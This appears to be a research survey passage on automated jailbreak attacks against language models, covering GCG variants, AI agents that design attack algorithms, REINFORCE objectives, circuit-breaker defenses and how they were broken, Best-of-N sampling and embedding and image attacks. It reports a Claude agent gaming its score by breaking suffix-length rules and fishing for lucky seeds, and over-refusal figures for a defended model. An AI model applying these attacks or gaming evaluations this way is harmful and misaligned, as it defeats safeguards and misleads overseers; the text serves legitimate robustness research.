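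*Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that if the gradient accurately predicted the effect of token swaps, GCG could make the top-ranked swap at each step instead of testing hundreds. The paper improves these predictions by changing the gradient.

Each block of a language model computes something from its input and adds the result back to that input, so the gradient travels backward through the block by two routes, one through the computation and one around it. In most blocks of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, Li and colleagues found that the two contributions pointed partly in opposite directions. They halved the contribution from the computation and otherwise left GCG unchanged. On 100 harmful requests, the share of suffixes that made the model output the exact target text rose from 54% to 72%. When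 they reduced the other contribution instead, the share fell to 0%. Combining the first change with an adjustment that used the model's internal activations raised the share to 87%, and the share of replies that a judge rated harmful rose from 38% to 68%.

The model was the same throughout, so GCG had missed a working suffix for about a third of the requests. The deliberately altered gradient, though wrong for tiny changes, works better because it is more useful for changes as large as a token swap. The true gradient is the exact derivative of the loss, but it is exact only for changes too small to make in text.

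### A search with random numbers for gradients

Measuring how much GCG gains from its gradient requires comparing it with searches that don't use one. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) compared 14 optimizers on four open models with 8 to 26 billion parameters, using 15 harmful requests and three random starts per request. Every optimizer had 20 tokens to work with, the same target replies and a limit of $3 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations, about as many as one original GCG run uses. For each run, they ranked the optimizers from 1 to 14 by the lowest loss reached.

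GCG's average rank was about 4.5, and two of its variants ranked better. MAC, which blends each gradient with those from earlier steps, averaged about 3.5. PAL, which makes small changes to how GCG samples and tests candidates, averaged about 3. A third variant, RAL, replaces PAL's gradient with random numbers and ranked about fifth. Gaps of less than 1.48 places between average ranks could be due to chance, so RAL was statistically indistinguishable from GCG. With no gradient to identify promising swaps, RAL tests 32 random candidates at each step and uses the exact loss to pick a good one.

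Gradients can still help. PAL beat GCG by more than the margin of error, while RAL, which is PAL without the gradient, ranked slightly behind GCG, so PAL did better with a gradient than without one. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because PAL tests 128 candidates per step. Computing gradients also uses part of the budget, which RAL can use for more tests. In GCG as originally published, the benefit of the gradient roughly offset the harm from its less effective settings.

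A failed GCG run is therefore about as informative as a failed run of well-organized trial and error. If single swaps chosen at random can steadily lower the loss, this also suggests that a series of small improvements leads to good suffixes. The search problem then looks more like the one in which an attacker can settle the positions one at a time, and a better optimizer would have those improvements to follow.

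Optimizers that reached a lower loss also tended to obtain more harmful replies, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The optimizers ranked in nearly the same order on a different task, writing passages that a search system will wrongly return for chosen queries. So some optimizers seem to be better in general.

But such rankings are relative, so the best of 14 optimizers could still miss most of the prompts that work. Ben-Tov and Sharif combined PAL's settings with MAC's treatment of gradients in a few lines of code, and the result had the best average rank, though its lead was within the margin of error. If such a small change can match or beat every published method in the comparison, those methods are probably not close to the best possible.

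### Starting points and breadth of search

GCG works on one suffix at a time, so it can get stuck when none of the swaps it tests would lower the loss. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) used GCG to find text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside Google's Gemma 2 2B. The starting text greatly affected whether the search succeeded, and prompts optimized in parallel often ended with very different losses. The task was not jailbreaking, but testers can compare losses across runs in the same way to check a jailbreak search, without needing a planted answer. A search that reliably found the best prompt would reach the same loss every time, so if the losses vary widely, most of the runs must have missed a better prompt.

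A good starting point can help a token search a great deal. Ben-Tov and Sharif optimized suffixes against Google's Gemma-3-12B and tested each one on 100 new requests. Starting from a handwritten jailbreak instead of random tokens more than doubled the median success, although results varied more from run to run. The handwritten text may account for some of the gain, since it might have worked on some requests without any optimization.

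An attacker can also spread the same budget over more attempts. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced one GCG run of 500 steps with ten runs of 30 steps. They then continued the four most promising suffixes for 50 steps each, again 500 steps in total. They optimized each suffix on 20 requests and tested it on 200. On the Llama 2 chat model, the success rate rose from 43.7% to 78.7%.

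Xiao and colleagues also changed the rule for choosing among suffixes. GCG uses the average loss over all the requests, while the new rule gives extra weight to the requests on which a suffix does worst. The success rate was 55.0% when they used the new rule only to decide which runs to continue, and 65.2% when they used it only to choose the final suffix. A good part of the improvement thus came from choosing better among suffixes the search had already found. Either way, a 500-step budget was enough to find much more effective suffixes, which the usual way of running GCG missed.

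### AI agents that rewrite the attack

People designed all of these improvements. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave the job to AI agents. They gave an agent the code and results of 33 published attack methods, plus a script that scored any new method under a fixed compute budget. The agent read the earlier results, proposed a new method, wrote the code, ran it on GPUs, looked at the score and started again. Its task was to improve the search algorithm, which then searched for the prompts. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

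In the main experiment, the algorithm had to choose 15 input tokens that would make a model output ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so the score depends on how well the algorithm searches. The task also tests whether the algorithm can find an answer known to exist, because 15 tokens leave room to ask the model to repeat the ten. The budget was $10^{17}$ operations, enough for roughly 300,000 evaluations on a 7-billion-parameter model, which is slightly more than a standard GCG run makes.

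For comparison, Panfilov and colleagues tuned the settings of the 25 best published methods with Optuna, a widely used tuning program. Each method got 100 trials on Qwen-2.5-7B. The best of these 2,500 trials reached a loss of 1.41. The agent's sixth version already had a lower loss, and its 82nd reached 0.12.

The tenfold difference applies to Qwen and the targets used during development. The table gives the average loss per target token on new targets for five models. The strongest tuned method was the one by Li and colleagues.

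| Model | GCG | GCG, tuned | Li and colleagues, tuned | Agent's version 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 5.32 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 3.55 | 3.27 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 1.68 | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 2.72 | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Average | 4.43 | 3.26 | 2.51 | 1.85 |

On average, the agent's method had a loss about a quarter lower than the best tuned method's. This comparison slightly favors the agent, because it developed its method on the first three models in the table, while Optuna tuned only on Qwen. On Llama-2-7B, the agent's method did worse than tuned GCG and no better than GCG with its original settings. On Gemma-2-2B, a 2024 method called ADC reached 0.27 without tuning, well ahead of everything in the table. No optimizer was best on every model, so a low success rate on a new model may only mean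 that the tester picked an unsuitable optimizer.

The agents' methods also did well against two models built for safety. Meta-SecAlign-70B is trained to resist prompt injection. Methods developed on the random-token task succeeded in all 50 injection tests, against 82% for the best tuned method. The researchers fed token sequences directly to the model, and some sequences might turn into different tokens if an attacker submitted them as text. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B is an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its method on the classifier itself, using a single harmful request. On 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, it succeeded 80% of the time, against 47.5% for the best existing method.

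One of the other agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the planted answer. Within eight attempts, it noticed that the ten target tokens fit into the 15 input tokens, and it started the search from a copy of the target. On new targets for Qwen, this gave a loss of 0.04. Panfilov and colleagues reasonably left the result out of their main comparison, since it doesn't measure search skill, but it does show that GCG missed a simple and much better solution. A loss of 0.04 per token means that the model typically gave each target token a probability of about 96%. GCG's loss after its full budget was 7.62, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 2,000.

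### How much room for improvement is left

Panfilov and colleagues found that most of the agents' gains came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting the settings. The agent's 82nd version mainly combined ADC, which keeps a weighted mixture of tokens at each position and gradually narrows it to one, with the reduced gradient contribution from Li and colleagues. On Qwen, ADC alone had a loss of 8.62, worse than GCG, and tuning lowered it only to 5.24. With the changed gradient and new settings, the loss was 0.27. Kimi K2.6, a model from another company, arrived at the same combination independently. The few new ideas were mostly ways to continue when progress stopped, such as replacing a few tokens at random.

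Both parts had been public since 2024, so anyone who tested a model's robustness with GCG alone after that could have used a far stronger search. Many testers had not even tuned GCG's settings. Tuned GCG averaged 3.26 over the five models, while the best of the 33 published methods averaged 3.23 with its usual settings. Tuning the 2023 algorithm therefore helped about as much as three years of published improvements to it. Some of those improvements do help on their own, however. The attack by Xu and colleagues also averaged 3.26 without its special loss, compared with 4.43 for untuned GCG, so its way of ranking candidates probably helps.

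The agents' improvements were also cheap. Each run used five GPUs and an ordinary subscription, which for Claude Code cost $200. If so few resources can improve on the best existing attacks, past evaluations probably missed many working prompts.

Future gains may also be smaller. Combining parts of old methods works only while good combinations remain, and Panfilov and colleagues suggest that two agents may have settled on the same combination because it is a local optimum. The agents also depended heavily on the methods they were given. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss was 2.12, instead of the 0.12 it reached with the full library. GPT-5.5 got stuck at 6.03 instead of 1.06. In one run against the safety classifier, Claude ran out of useful improvements and began to game the score by using longer suffixes than the rules allowed, looking for lucky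 random seeds and starting each run from the previous best suffix. Its training loss fell sharply, but the methods were no better on new requests.

Panfilov and colleagues suspect that their setup limited the agents. An agent had to run a complete attack to test any idea, whereas a human researcher would test parts of an idea and examine what went wrong. They treat their results as a lower bound on what research agents can do. That seems right, because an agent running out of ideas shows only that the next improvement is hard for it to find.

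The planted answer is a better measure of how much the search could still improve. On Qwen, the agent's 0.27 is fairly close to the 0.04 achieved by copying the target, so there is little left to gain on that task. On Llama-2-7B, no method, tuned or untuned, human or AI-designed, got below 3.05. If asking for a repetition works there as it does on Qwen, every optimizer in the comparison is missing a better answer. A tester who gets a low success rate on a new model can't tell whether the search has little left to gain or is missing a better answer without running a known-answer test on that model too.

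## When the search works but aims at the wrong target

A better optimizer helps an attacker only if improving its objective also makes harmful replies more likely. GCG and most of its successors minimize the token-forcing loss, which falls as the model becomes more likely to open its reply with a fixed phrase such as "Sure, here is". A search can fail to force that phrase even though a different opening would have led to a harmful answer, or it can force the phrase and the model can still go on to refuse. In both cases the attack success rate is low because of the objective, and a stronger optimizer wouldn't raise it much.

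### Why the opening phrase is a poor target

The objective an attacker really wants is easy to write down. If $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of all harmful replies to a request, the attacker should look for the prompt $x$ that minimizes

$$-\log \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} p(y \mid x).$$

Nobody can compute this sum, because $\mathcal{Y}$ contains too many replies. A judge can assess one reply at a time, but it usually answers only yes or no. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) gives this as its reason for keeping the token-forcing loss, which changes slightly with every change to the prompt and so can guide the search.

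In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) measured what attackers lose by this substitution. They ran 800 GCG attacks on four models and labeled the replies by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model, but for different reasons. Llama 2 mostly refused, while Gemma 2 rarely refused but usually gave an incomplete or off-topic answer. One reply to a request about planting a bomb on a plane gave gardening tips. Attacks that reached a lower loss were refused less often, but more than 80% of them still failed.

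To rule out the optimizer as the cause, Zhu and colleagues wrote the target phrase into the start of the model's reply themselves, which brings the loss to zero, and let the model continue. Direct refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than GCG's. A perfect optimizer for this phrase would beat that result only if its suffix also happened to change what the model wrote afterward.

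The target phrase can also be harder to elicit than it needs to be. Llama 3 rarely starts a reply with "Sure" but often starts with "Here", and dropping the "Sure" gave GCG lower losses and more successes. Zhu and colleagues then chose openings for each model that were already fairly likely and that the model would follow with a full answer. GCG's success rate on Llama 3 rose from 16% to 70%. The optimizer and the model were the same in both tests, so for at least half of the requests, GCG was able to find a working suffix but failed to do so when given the usual target.

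### Circuit breakers and their original results

Circuit breakers are a good case for separating the two kinds of failure because so many teams have attacked them. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the defense. Andy Zou also led the work on GCG, and several of the researchers worked at Gray Swan AI, a security company. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse but leaves its harmful abilities intact, so a jailbreak that gets past the refusal can still elicit them. Circuit breakers are meant to make the model's output incoherent when it begins to produce harmful content, whatever the prompt was.

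The training compares the model with a frozen copy of itself. Let $h_0(x)$ be the copy's internal activations on a text $x$, and $h(x)$ those of the model in training. One set of texts contains harmful answers, $x_s$, and another contains ordinary conversations, $x_r$. The two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(h_0(x_s), h(x_s))\bigr), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \lVert h_0(x_r) - h(x_r)\rVert_2 .$$

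Lowering $\mathcal{L}_s$ makes the activations on harmful text perpendicular to the original ones, so the rest of the network can no longer use them. Lowering $\mathcal{L}_r$ keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were. Training starts with all the weight on $\mathcal{L}_s$ and gradually shifts it until the two losses count equally. Llama 3 refuses most harmful requests, so Zou and colleagues removed the requests and trained it on the harmful answers alone, to reach the activations that a refusal normally prevents.

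They argued that the method is "attack-agnostic", because the activations behind a harmful answer don't depend on which attack produced it. They tested it on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests with its own AI judge. The average success rate across nine attacks and the plain request fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and from 76.7% to 9.8% on a Mistral model. Scores on general ability tests hardly changed.

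GCG's success rate on Llama 3 fell from 44.5% on the original model to 2.5% on the defended one. In the same results, when the testers wrote the start of the reply themselves, the rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. Forcing a compliant opening therefore gains an attacker almost nothing on the defended model, which breaks down afterward. Even a perfect search for GCG's target phrase would probably have scored close to 2.5%, so that score is very weak evidence about whether other suffixes work.

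### A better optimizer for the same attack

Zou and colleagues also attacked the embeddings directly, which they regarded as an unrealistically strong attack. It succeeded for 15.7% of requests on the defended Mistral model and 9.6% on the defended Llama 3. Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler repeated this test in 2024 with two changes that required no extra compute. They started from different embeddings, and they replaced ordinary gradient descent with signed gradient descent, which uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient and so changes every number in the embeddings by the same amount. The success rates rose to 57.2% and 51.7%. When they checked several replies per attack instead of one, both rates were 100%.

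The new optimizer and starting point removed slightly less than half of the apparent resistance to the original embedding attack, and checking more replies removed the rest. These results refuted the claim that the defense doesn't depend on the attack, but they didn't explain GCG's low score on text.

### Rewarding the replies themselves

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, kept GCG's way of proposing and testing swaps but replaced its objective. Their attack looks for the prompt that maximizes the judge's average score over the replies the model would give:

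$$\max_x\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(y)\,].$$

Here $r(y)$ is the score of reply $y$, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. If the judge is well calibrated, this average is the probability of a harmful reply. The judge itself supplies no usable gradient, but REINFORCE, a method from 1992, gets around that with the identity

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r(y)\, \nabla_x \log P(y \mid x)\,\bigr].$$

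On the right-hand side, the only thing to differentiate is the log-probability of a reply, which GCG already does for its target phrase. The judge's score enters as a plain number. With $K$ replies $y_1, \dots, y_K$, the attack estimates the gradient, up to a constant factor, as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Bigl(r(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r(y_j)\Bigr)\nabla_x \log P(y_i \mid x).$$

The bracket is each reply's reward minus the average reward of the others. If one of four replies is harmful and gets a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, the harmful reply has a weight of 1 and the others have −1/3, so the search makes the harmful reply more likely and the harmless ones less likely. The token-forcing loss is the special case in which the attack always "samples" the same target phrase and gives it a reward of 1.

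If all four replies are refusals, every weight is zero and the formula gives no direction. This is normal at the start of an attack on a safety-trained model. Geisler and colleagues therefore add a small correction that pushes the search away from replies that are all harmless. For the four replies, they use a random reply, the greedy reply, a "seed" reply that begins with the usual target phrase, and the most likely harmful reply found so far, if there is one. The estimate is no longer unbiased, but the search has a direction from the first step.

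On 200 HarmBench requests, the new objective raised GCG's success rate from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 and from 32% to 56% on Llama 2. The attack still beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin when it proposed swaps at random and used the new objective only to pick the best candidate, so the improvement did not depend on a better gradient. In one run on Llama 3, the model's greedy reply became harmful at step 17, and from then on the seed reply became less likely. An attack minimizing the token-forcing loss for that reply would have scored those later prompts as worse.

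Geisler and colleagues raised GCG's success rate against circuit breakers on Llama 3 from 2% to 23% by replacing the token-forcing loss with the REINFORCE objective. Their paper's summary reports a rise from 2% to 50%, but the 50% comes from an easier test. In that test, they kept only the requests for which they had already broken the undefended Llama 3, and they used the harmful replies from those attacks as seeds. If those requests made up 73% of the full set, as in their main test, 50% of them is about 37% of the full set.

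A smaller experiment compared the two objectives more fairly by giving both opening phrases chosen for the model by Zhu and colleagues' method. Token-forcing succeeded 14% of the time and REINFORCE 50%. Choosing better phrases helps, but much less than rewarding actual replies.

These rates could be somewhat too high, because the same judge supplied the rewards and scored the results, and an optimizer can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. Geisler and colleagues published random examples and saw no systematic problem in them, though they noted that the defended model often begins to stutter late in its replies. Some of the successes may therefore be harmful text of little practical use.

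### The argument on LessWrong

Months before the REINFORCE results, *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had already blamed the objective. Every attack in the original evaluation relied on forcing an opening such as "Sure, here are instructions". When the target instead began with the first item of a numbered list, GCG broke the defended model, which the post called a moderate vulnerability. The post also tried an objective based on internal activations, searching for a prompt that makes the model's activations resemble those of a copy altered to be more toxic. This broke the model easily, even when the prompt had to be fluent. In the final attack, the attacker only submits text and does not edit the model's internals.

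One commenter objected that the writers had picked the target phrase on a single request and then tested it on that same request. The attack also needed a person or a second model to write a plausible opening, which the commenter thought developers could easily train against. The commenter would consider it a very strong result if circuit breakers forced an attacker to run GCG four times as often per success, with a hand-picked target each time. The writers replied that the phrase was only the fourth they had tried, that there are many possible openings, and that they knew of no model that had come close to resisting all of them. Another participant argued that single cases are informative when the claim is about the worst case.

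The two sides were partly answering different questions. One broken request shows that harmful prompts exist and that the original attacks missed them, but not how many requests are vulnerable or how much work an attacker needs. The later figures partly support the objection, because even with carefully chosen phrases, token-forcing had a success rate of only 14% in Geisler and colleagues' experiment. Changing the phrase alone would not have broken the defense for most requests. But a defense that makes an attack take four times as much work only delays attackers and doesn't remove the harmful prompts.

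The argument was also about how the defense affects honest users. The post reported that refusals of harmless prompts rose from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a collection of innocent requests that sound suspicious. For instance, the defended model refused to help someone who had Covid and wanted treatment "without breaking the law". On a sample of real conversations, the refusal rates were close to those Zou and colleagues had reported, so the extra refusals seem to occur mostly on prompts with alarming words. Some commenters saw no great harm in that, but it affects how to interpret the attack success rates, since a model can lower them simply by refusing more.

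Later work found that circuit breakers also made a model less capable. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that Llama 3 scored 42.84 with circuit breakers and 75.44 without them on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The paper suggests that the defended model may have been producing nonsense. Zou and colleagues had reported almost no loss of ability on the tests they chose.

### Attacks that aren't limited to a short suffix

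Nasr and colleagues got past circuit breakers for 100% of the HarmBench requests they tried, and checked the successes by hand. Geisler and colleagues use reinforcement learning to adjust the tokens of one prompt, whereas Nasr and colleagues use it to train a second language model to write prompts. This model generates a group of prompts, each prompt is scored, and a training method called GRPO shifts the model's weights toward the kinds of prompts that scored better than the rest of their group. Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on compute because they wanted to know whether the defense could be broken, not how much compute that would take.

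This attack changes the objective, the search method and the length of the prompt all at once, so we can't tell from the gap between 23% and 100% which change mattered most. The attack does show that harmful prompts for this model exist as ordinary text for every request in the test. Many of those requests may still have no working suffix of 20 tokens.

Attacks spread over several turns also work. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) ran Crescendo, an automated attack that gradually leads up to the harmful request, 20 times for each of ten goals. An AI judge scored 54.2% of the attempts on the defended model as successful, only slightly fewer than on the original Llama 3. The judge was sometimes wrong, so that figure is rough, but manual versions of five of the attacks succeeded.

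A tester who uses only standard attacks can still conclude that the defense holds. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025), published months after the REINFORCE attack, compared attacks on the circuit-breaker model. Only one worked, succeeding on 25.79% of requests by removing several refusal-related directions from the model's activations. GCG with its usual objective was among those that failed.

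### Spending compute on replies

An attacker can also get closer to the real objective without changing the loss, by sampling more replies. A GCG run usually ends with a single greedy reply, which takes less than 0.01% of the compute to generate. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) treated an attack as a fixed budget to divide between improving the prompt and sampling replies to it. They ran five attacks on four models with 100 HarmBench requests, saved the prompt from every step, and sampled many replies to each prompt. They could then calculate what any division of the budget would have achieved.

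One GCG step takes about as much compute as generating 92 replies of 256 tokens, so 200 replies take little more compute than two steps, out of a usual run of 500. Beyer and colleagues found that matching the original attacks' harm took the least compute with 100 to 200 replies, and that attackers who wanted more harm should sample even more. At equal compute, extra sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. The table shows GCG with its usual objective after 250 steps.

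| Model | One reply | 50 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover from harmful openings | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 11% |

The Llama 2 variant comes from Qi and colleagues, who trained it to return to a refusal even after starting a harmful reply. With one reply sampled per prompt, it looks nearly as robust as the circuit-breaker model, but with 50, attacks succeed on half of the requests. Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 with one reply but less safe with 50. The circuit-breaker model holds up much better under repeated sampling, so attacks probably missed its weaknesses more because of their objective than because they sampled too few replies.

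Beyer and colleagues also found that as a GCG attack proceeds, the model refuses less often, but the replies that aren't refusals become no more harmful. They expected this of the token-forcing loss, which rewards only compliance. But they saw almost the same pattern with the REINFORCE objective, which rewards harm, and could not explain why. Rewarding harm may therefore work mainly by finding more ways around a refusal.

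Their own alternative objective makes the first token of the reply as unpredictable as possible, so that repeated samples begin in many different ways. It doesn't take harm into account. On Llama 3.1, with 50 replies per request, five steps with this objective gave a success rate of 64%. Five steps of token-forcing gave 46%, the same as sending the request 50 times with no suffix. After 250 steps the two were close, at 84% for the unpredictability objective and 79% for token-forcing. Against circuit breakers, the unpredictability objective did worse than token-forcing (7% versus 11%), so unpredictability isn't a reliable substitute for harm either.

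Evaluations can also miss prompts that worked partway through the search. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for attack research, tests the prompt from every step by default, because most frameworks test only the last prompt or the one with the best loss. When the loss is a poor guide to the model's replies, as in the run on Llama 3 described above, a framework that tests only one prompt can discard another that works.

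### Many prompts or many replies

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) does not use a loss at all. Its program makes random changes to a request, such as scrambled letters and odd capitalization, asks for one reply, and repeats this until a judge flags a reply as harmful. With up to 10,000 tries per request, it succeeded for 52% of requests on Llama 3 with circuit breakers. After some tuning of the system prompt, it also succeeded for 67% on Cygnet, Gray Swan's stronger model. In Cygnet's original evaluation, the attack success rate was 0% on every test except the embedding attack.

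By Beyer and colleagues' conversion, generating 10,000 replies takes about as much compute as 110 GCG steps, less than a quarter of a standard run, not counting the compute for judging. The comparison is loose because Hughes and colleagues also counted partial answers as successes. Even so, varying prompts at random and checking the actual replies did far better against this defense than a gradient-guided search aimed at an opening phrase.

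Hughes and colleagues take one reply per prompt, whereas Beyer and colleagues recommend a hundred or more. Both can be right, because their prompts take very different amounts of compute to produce. Suppose half of all prompts never work and the other half work 2% of the time. One hundred fresh prompts with one reply each give a 63% chance of at least one harmful reply. One hundred replies to a single prompt give only 43%, since that prompt may never work. For the same number of replies, fresh prompts are never worse on average, because, as *Escaping Alignment* (2026) notes, only the average success probability matters when each prompt gets one reply. Randomly capitalizing letters takes almost no compute, so an attacker using that method should keep changing the prompt. Producing a new GCG prompt takes as much compute as 92 replies, so it makes sense to sample the existing one many times.

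Extra tries help only if they differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the variation has to come from either the prompt or the system under attack. With greedy decoding, sending the same prompt again adds nothing. Hughes and colleagues had both kinds of variation. When they sent a successful prompt again, it produced another harmful reply only about 20% of the time, so a tester who retried each one once would have dismissed most of their jailbreaks.

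Sampling more replies gives the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, 50 harmless replies will produce at least one false success about 5% of the time, and 10,000 almost always will. Judges can be much worse than that. Zhu and colleagues labeled GCG attacks against Gemma 2 by hand and found that about 10% had succeeded, while existing judges estimated up to nearly 40%. To deal with this problem, Hughes and colleagues read every reply that their judge had flagged.

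## What success in embedding space implies about text

Models defended with circuit breakers mostly resisted GCG, which searches over text tokens, but failed against attacks that changed the input embeddings directly. Other models show the same gap, and some researchers take it as a sign that token searches are missing text prompts that would elicit harmful output. That inference depends on how closely text can reproduce the effects of embedding attacks.

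### Attacks on the vectors themselves

An embedding attack leaves the model's weights alone and changes the vectors that the model receives in place of tokens. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, ran an early version against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They used the same kind of target as GCG, an opening that agrees to the request, but adjusted all the attacked vectors $e$ at once:

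$$e^{t+1} = e^{t} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_e \mathcal{L}(e^{t})\bigr).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the vectors can move any distance. The model gave the target opening for every request after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes, whereas a standard GCG run makes 256,000 evaluations. The optimized vectors did not correspond to words, and they can't be used directly on another model because every model has its own embedding space.

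*Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) tested the method more widely. The researchers appended one or more free vectors to each harmful request and attacked Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and Llama Guard, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. They checked the reply repeatedly during the optimization and counted the attack as successful if any check succeeded. By that measure, the success rate was 100% on every model, except for 99.4% on Vicuna with a single vector. When they counted only the first reply that began with the target opening, one of the 100% figures dropped to 68.5%.

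These rates count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reran the appended-vector attack and counted a reply as harmful only if two AI judges agreed that it was. On Llama-3.2-3B, the attack succeeded for 82.7% of requests under the refusal-phrase test but 18.1% under the judges' test. The 2024 results are therefore good evidence that embedding attacks can suppress refusals, but weaker evidence that they nearly always obtain harmful content.

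Li and colleagues also introduced an attack that changes the vectors of the request itself and penalizes large changes. The table shows success rates according to the two judges on AdvBench, the 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG.

| Model | GCG suffix | Appended vectors | Altered request vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 29.0% | 46.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 37.5% | 49.2% | 71.7% |
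| Qwen3-4B | 8.5% | 18.3% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.5% | 18.1% | 75.6% |

Some of the new attack's advantage in the last column comes from its objective, because it got up to four attempts per request, each with a different target opening. On Llama 2, the share of its replies without a refusal phrase was 21.7% after the first attempt and 59.6% after the fourth. GCG reached 55.4% on the same measure.

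The table also contains a sign that embedding searches miss solutions. Every token suffix is a sequence of vectors, so the best sequence of vectors must do at least as well as the best token suffix of the same length. Yet on Llama-3.2, GCG did slightly better than the appended vectors. On HarmBench requests, a token attack called BEAST succeeded against Vicuna 43.8% of the time, compared with 33.4% for the appended vectors. *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation* (2025) also found a standard embedding attack unstable, with success rates from 41.9% to 89.2%. Searching is much easier in a continuous space, but the attacker still needs a good objective and optimizer.

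### Images as a way in

Ordinary users can't submit embeddings, but they can upload images to many models. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues attacked Mini GPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter, three open systems that accept both text and images. In Mini GPT-4, for example, one network turns the image into vectors in the language model's embedding space, and the language model processes them alongside the text. The whole path from pixel to reply is differentiable, so an attacker can improve the image by gradient descent.

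Carlini and colleagues started from random pixels, chose a toxic phrase as the target, and ran up to 500 steps with almost no limit on how much the image could change. They succeeded in every case on every system. One of these systems, Mini GPT-4, uses an unmodified Vicuna as its language model. When they attacked Vicuna through text, their better method succeeded only 8% of the time.

The image results were one reason for the conjecture that a better text attack would work, and GCG soon confirmed it for Vicuna. This supports the inference, but Vicuna had only light safety training, so its failure is weak evidence about models that developers have trained to resist attacks.

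### The inference from vectors to text

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some embeddings make a safety-trained model produce harmful replies.
2. Some token sequences have a similar enough effect inside the model.
3. So some text prompts make the model produce harmful replies.

The first premise needs checking, because an attacker may be able to put the harmful text into the vectors. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023), Stanislav Fort found that an attacker can dictate up to about 100 tokens of output by changing the activations of a single token. An attacker who forces a reply word for word in this way already had the content, just as if they had asked the model to repeat it.

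Testers can rule this out by optimizing one set of vectors on some requests and testing it on others. Schwinn and colleagues optimized a set on 130 AdvBench requests, and it suppressed refusals for 93.6% of the other 390. The set can't have contained the answers to those 390 requests, because they played no part in the optimization. Schwinn and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The model correctly answered 3.6% of 55 questions about the books without an attack and up to 30.9% with one, close to the original Llama 2's 34.5%. The target openings did not contain the answers.

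The first premise is therefore well supported for the models tested. Successful embedding attacks of this kind show that a model has harmful knowledge, so any resistance to text prompts must come from its refusals rather than from a lack of that knowledge.

### Exact matches and similar effects

The second premise is much harder to establish. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) studies a related attack called activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations at every token. For instance, subtracting a "refusal" vector makes many models answer requests they would normally refuse. The paper examines whether any prompt could produce the same activations as steering.

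There is a proof that, with probability one over the model's random starting weights, no prompt can exactly reproduce the activations created by adding a steering vector. The set of prompts is countable, so the activations that prompts produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a vector to one of those points has probability zero of landing exactly on another. The proof covers the usual way of computing a steering vector, which is to average activations over two groups of prompts and take the difference. If someone picks a vector to create a match at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next.

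This theorem and Jiang and Haghtalab's can both be true of the same model. Theirs shows that an attacker can produce any chosen output by selecting input vectors from the whole continuous space, while this one limits the attacker to prompts.

Mishra and colleagues correctly conclude that success with steering does not imply that a model is vulnerable to text prompts. But their theorem does not show that text can't achieve the same result. It builds on an earlier proof that two different prompts almost surely never produce identical activations. Two differently worded jailbreaks therefore almost surely have different activations, yet both can work. An attacker needs only a similar effect, but the theorem covers only exact matches. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work.

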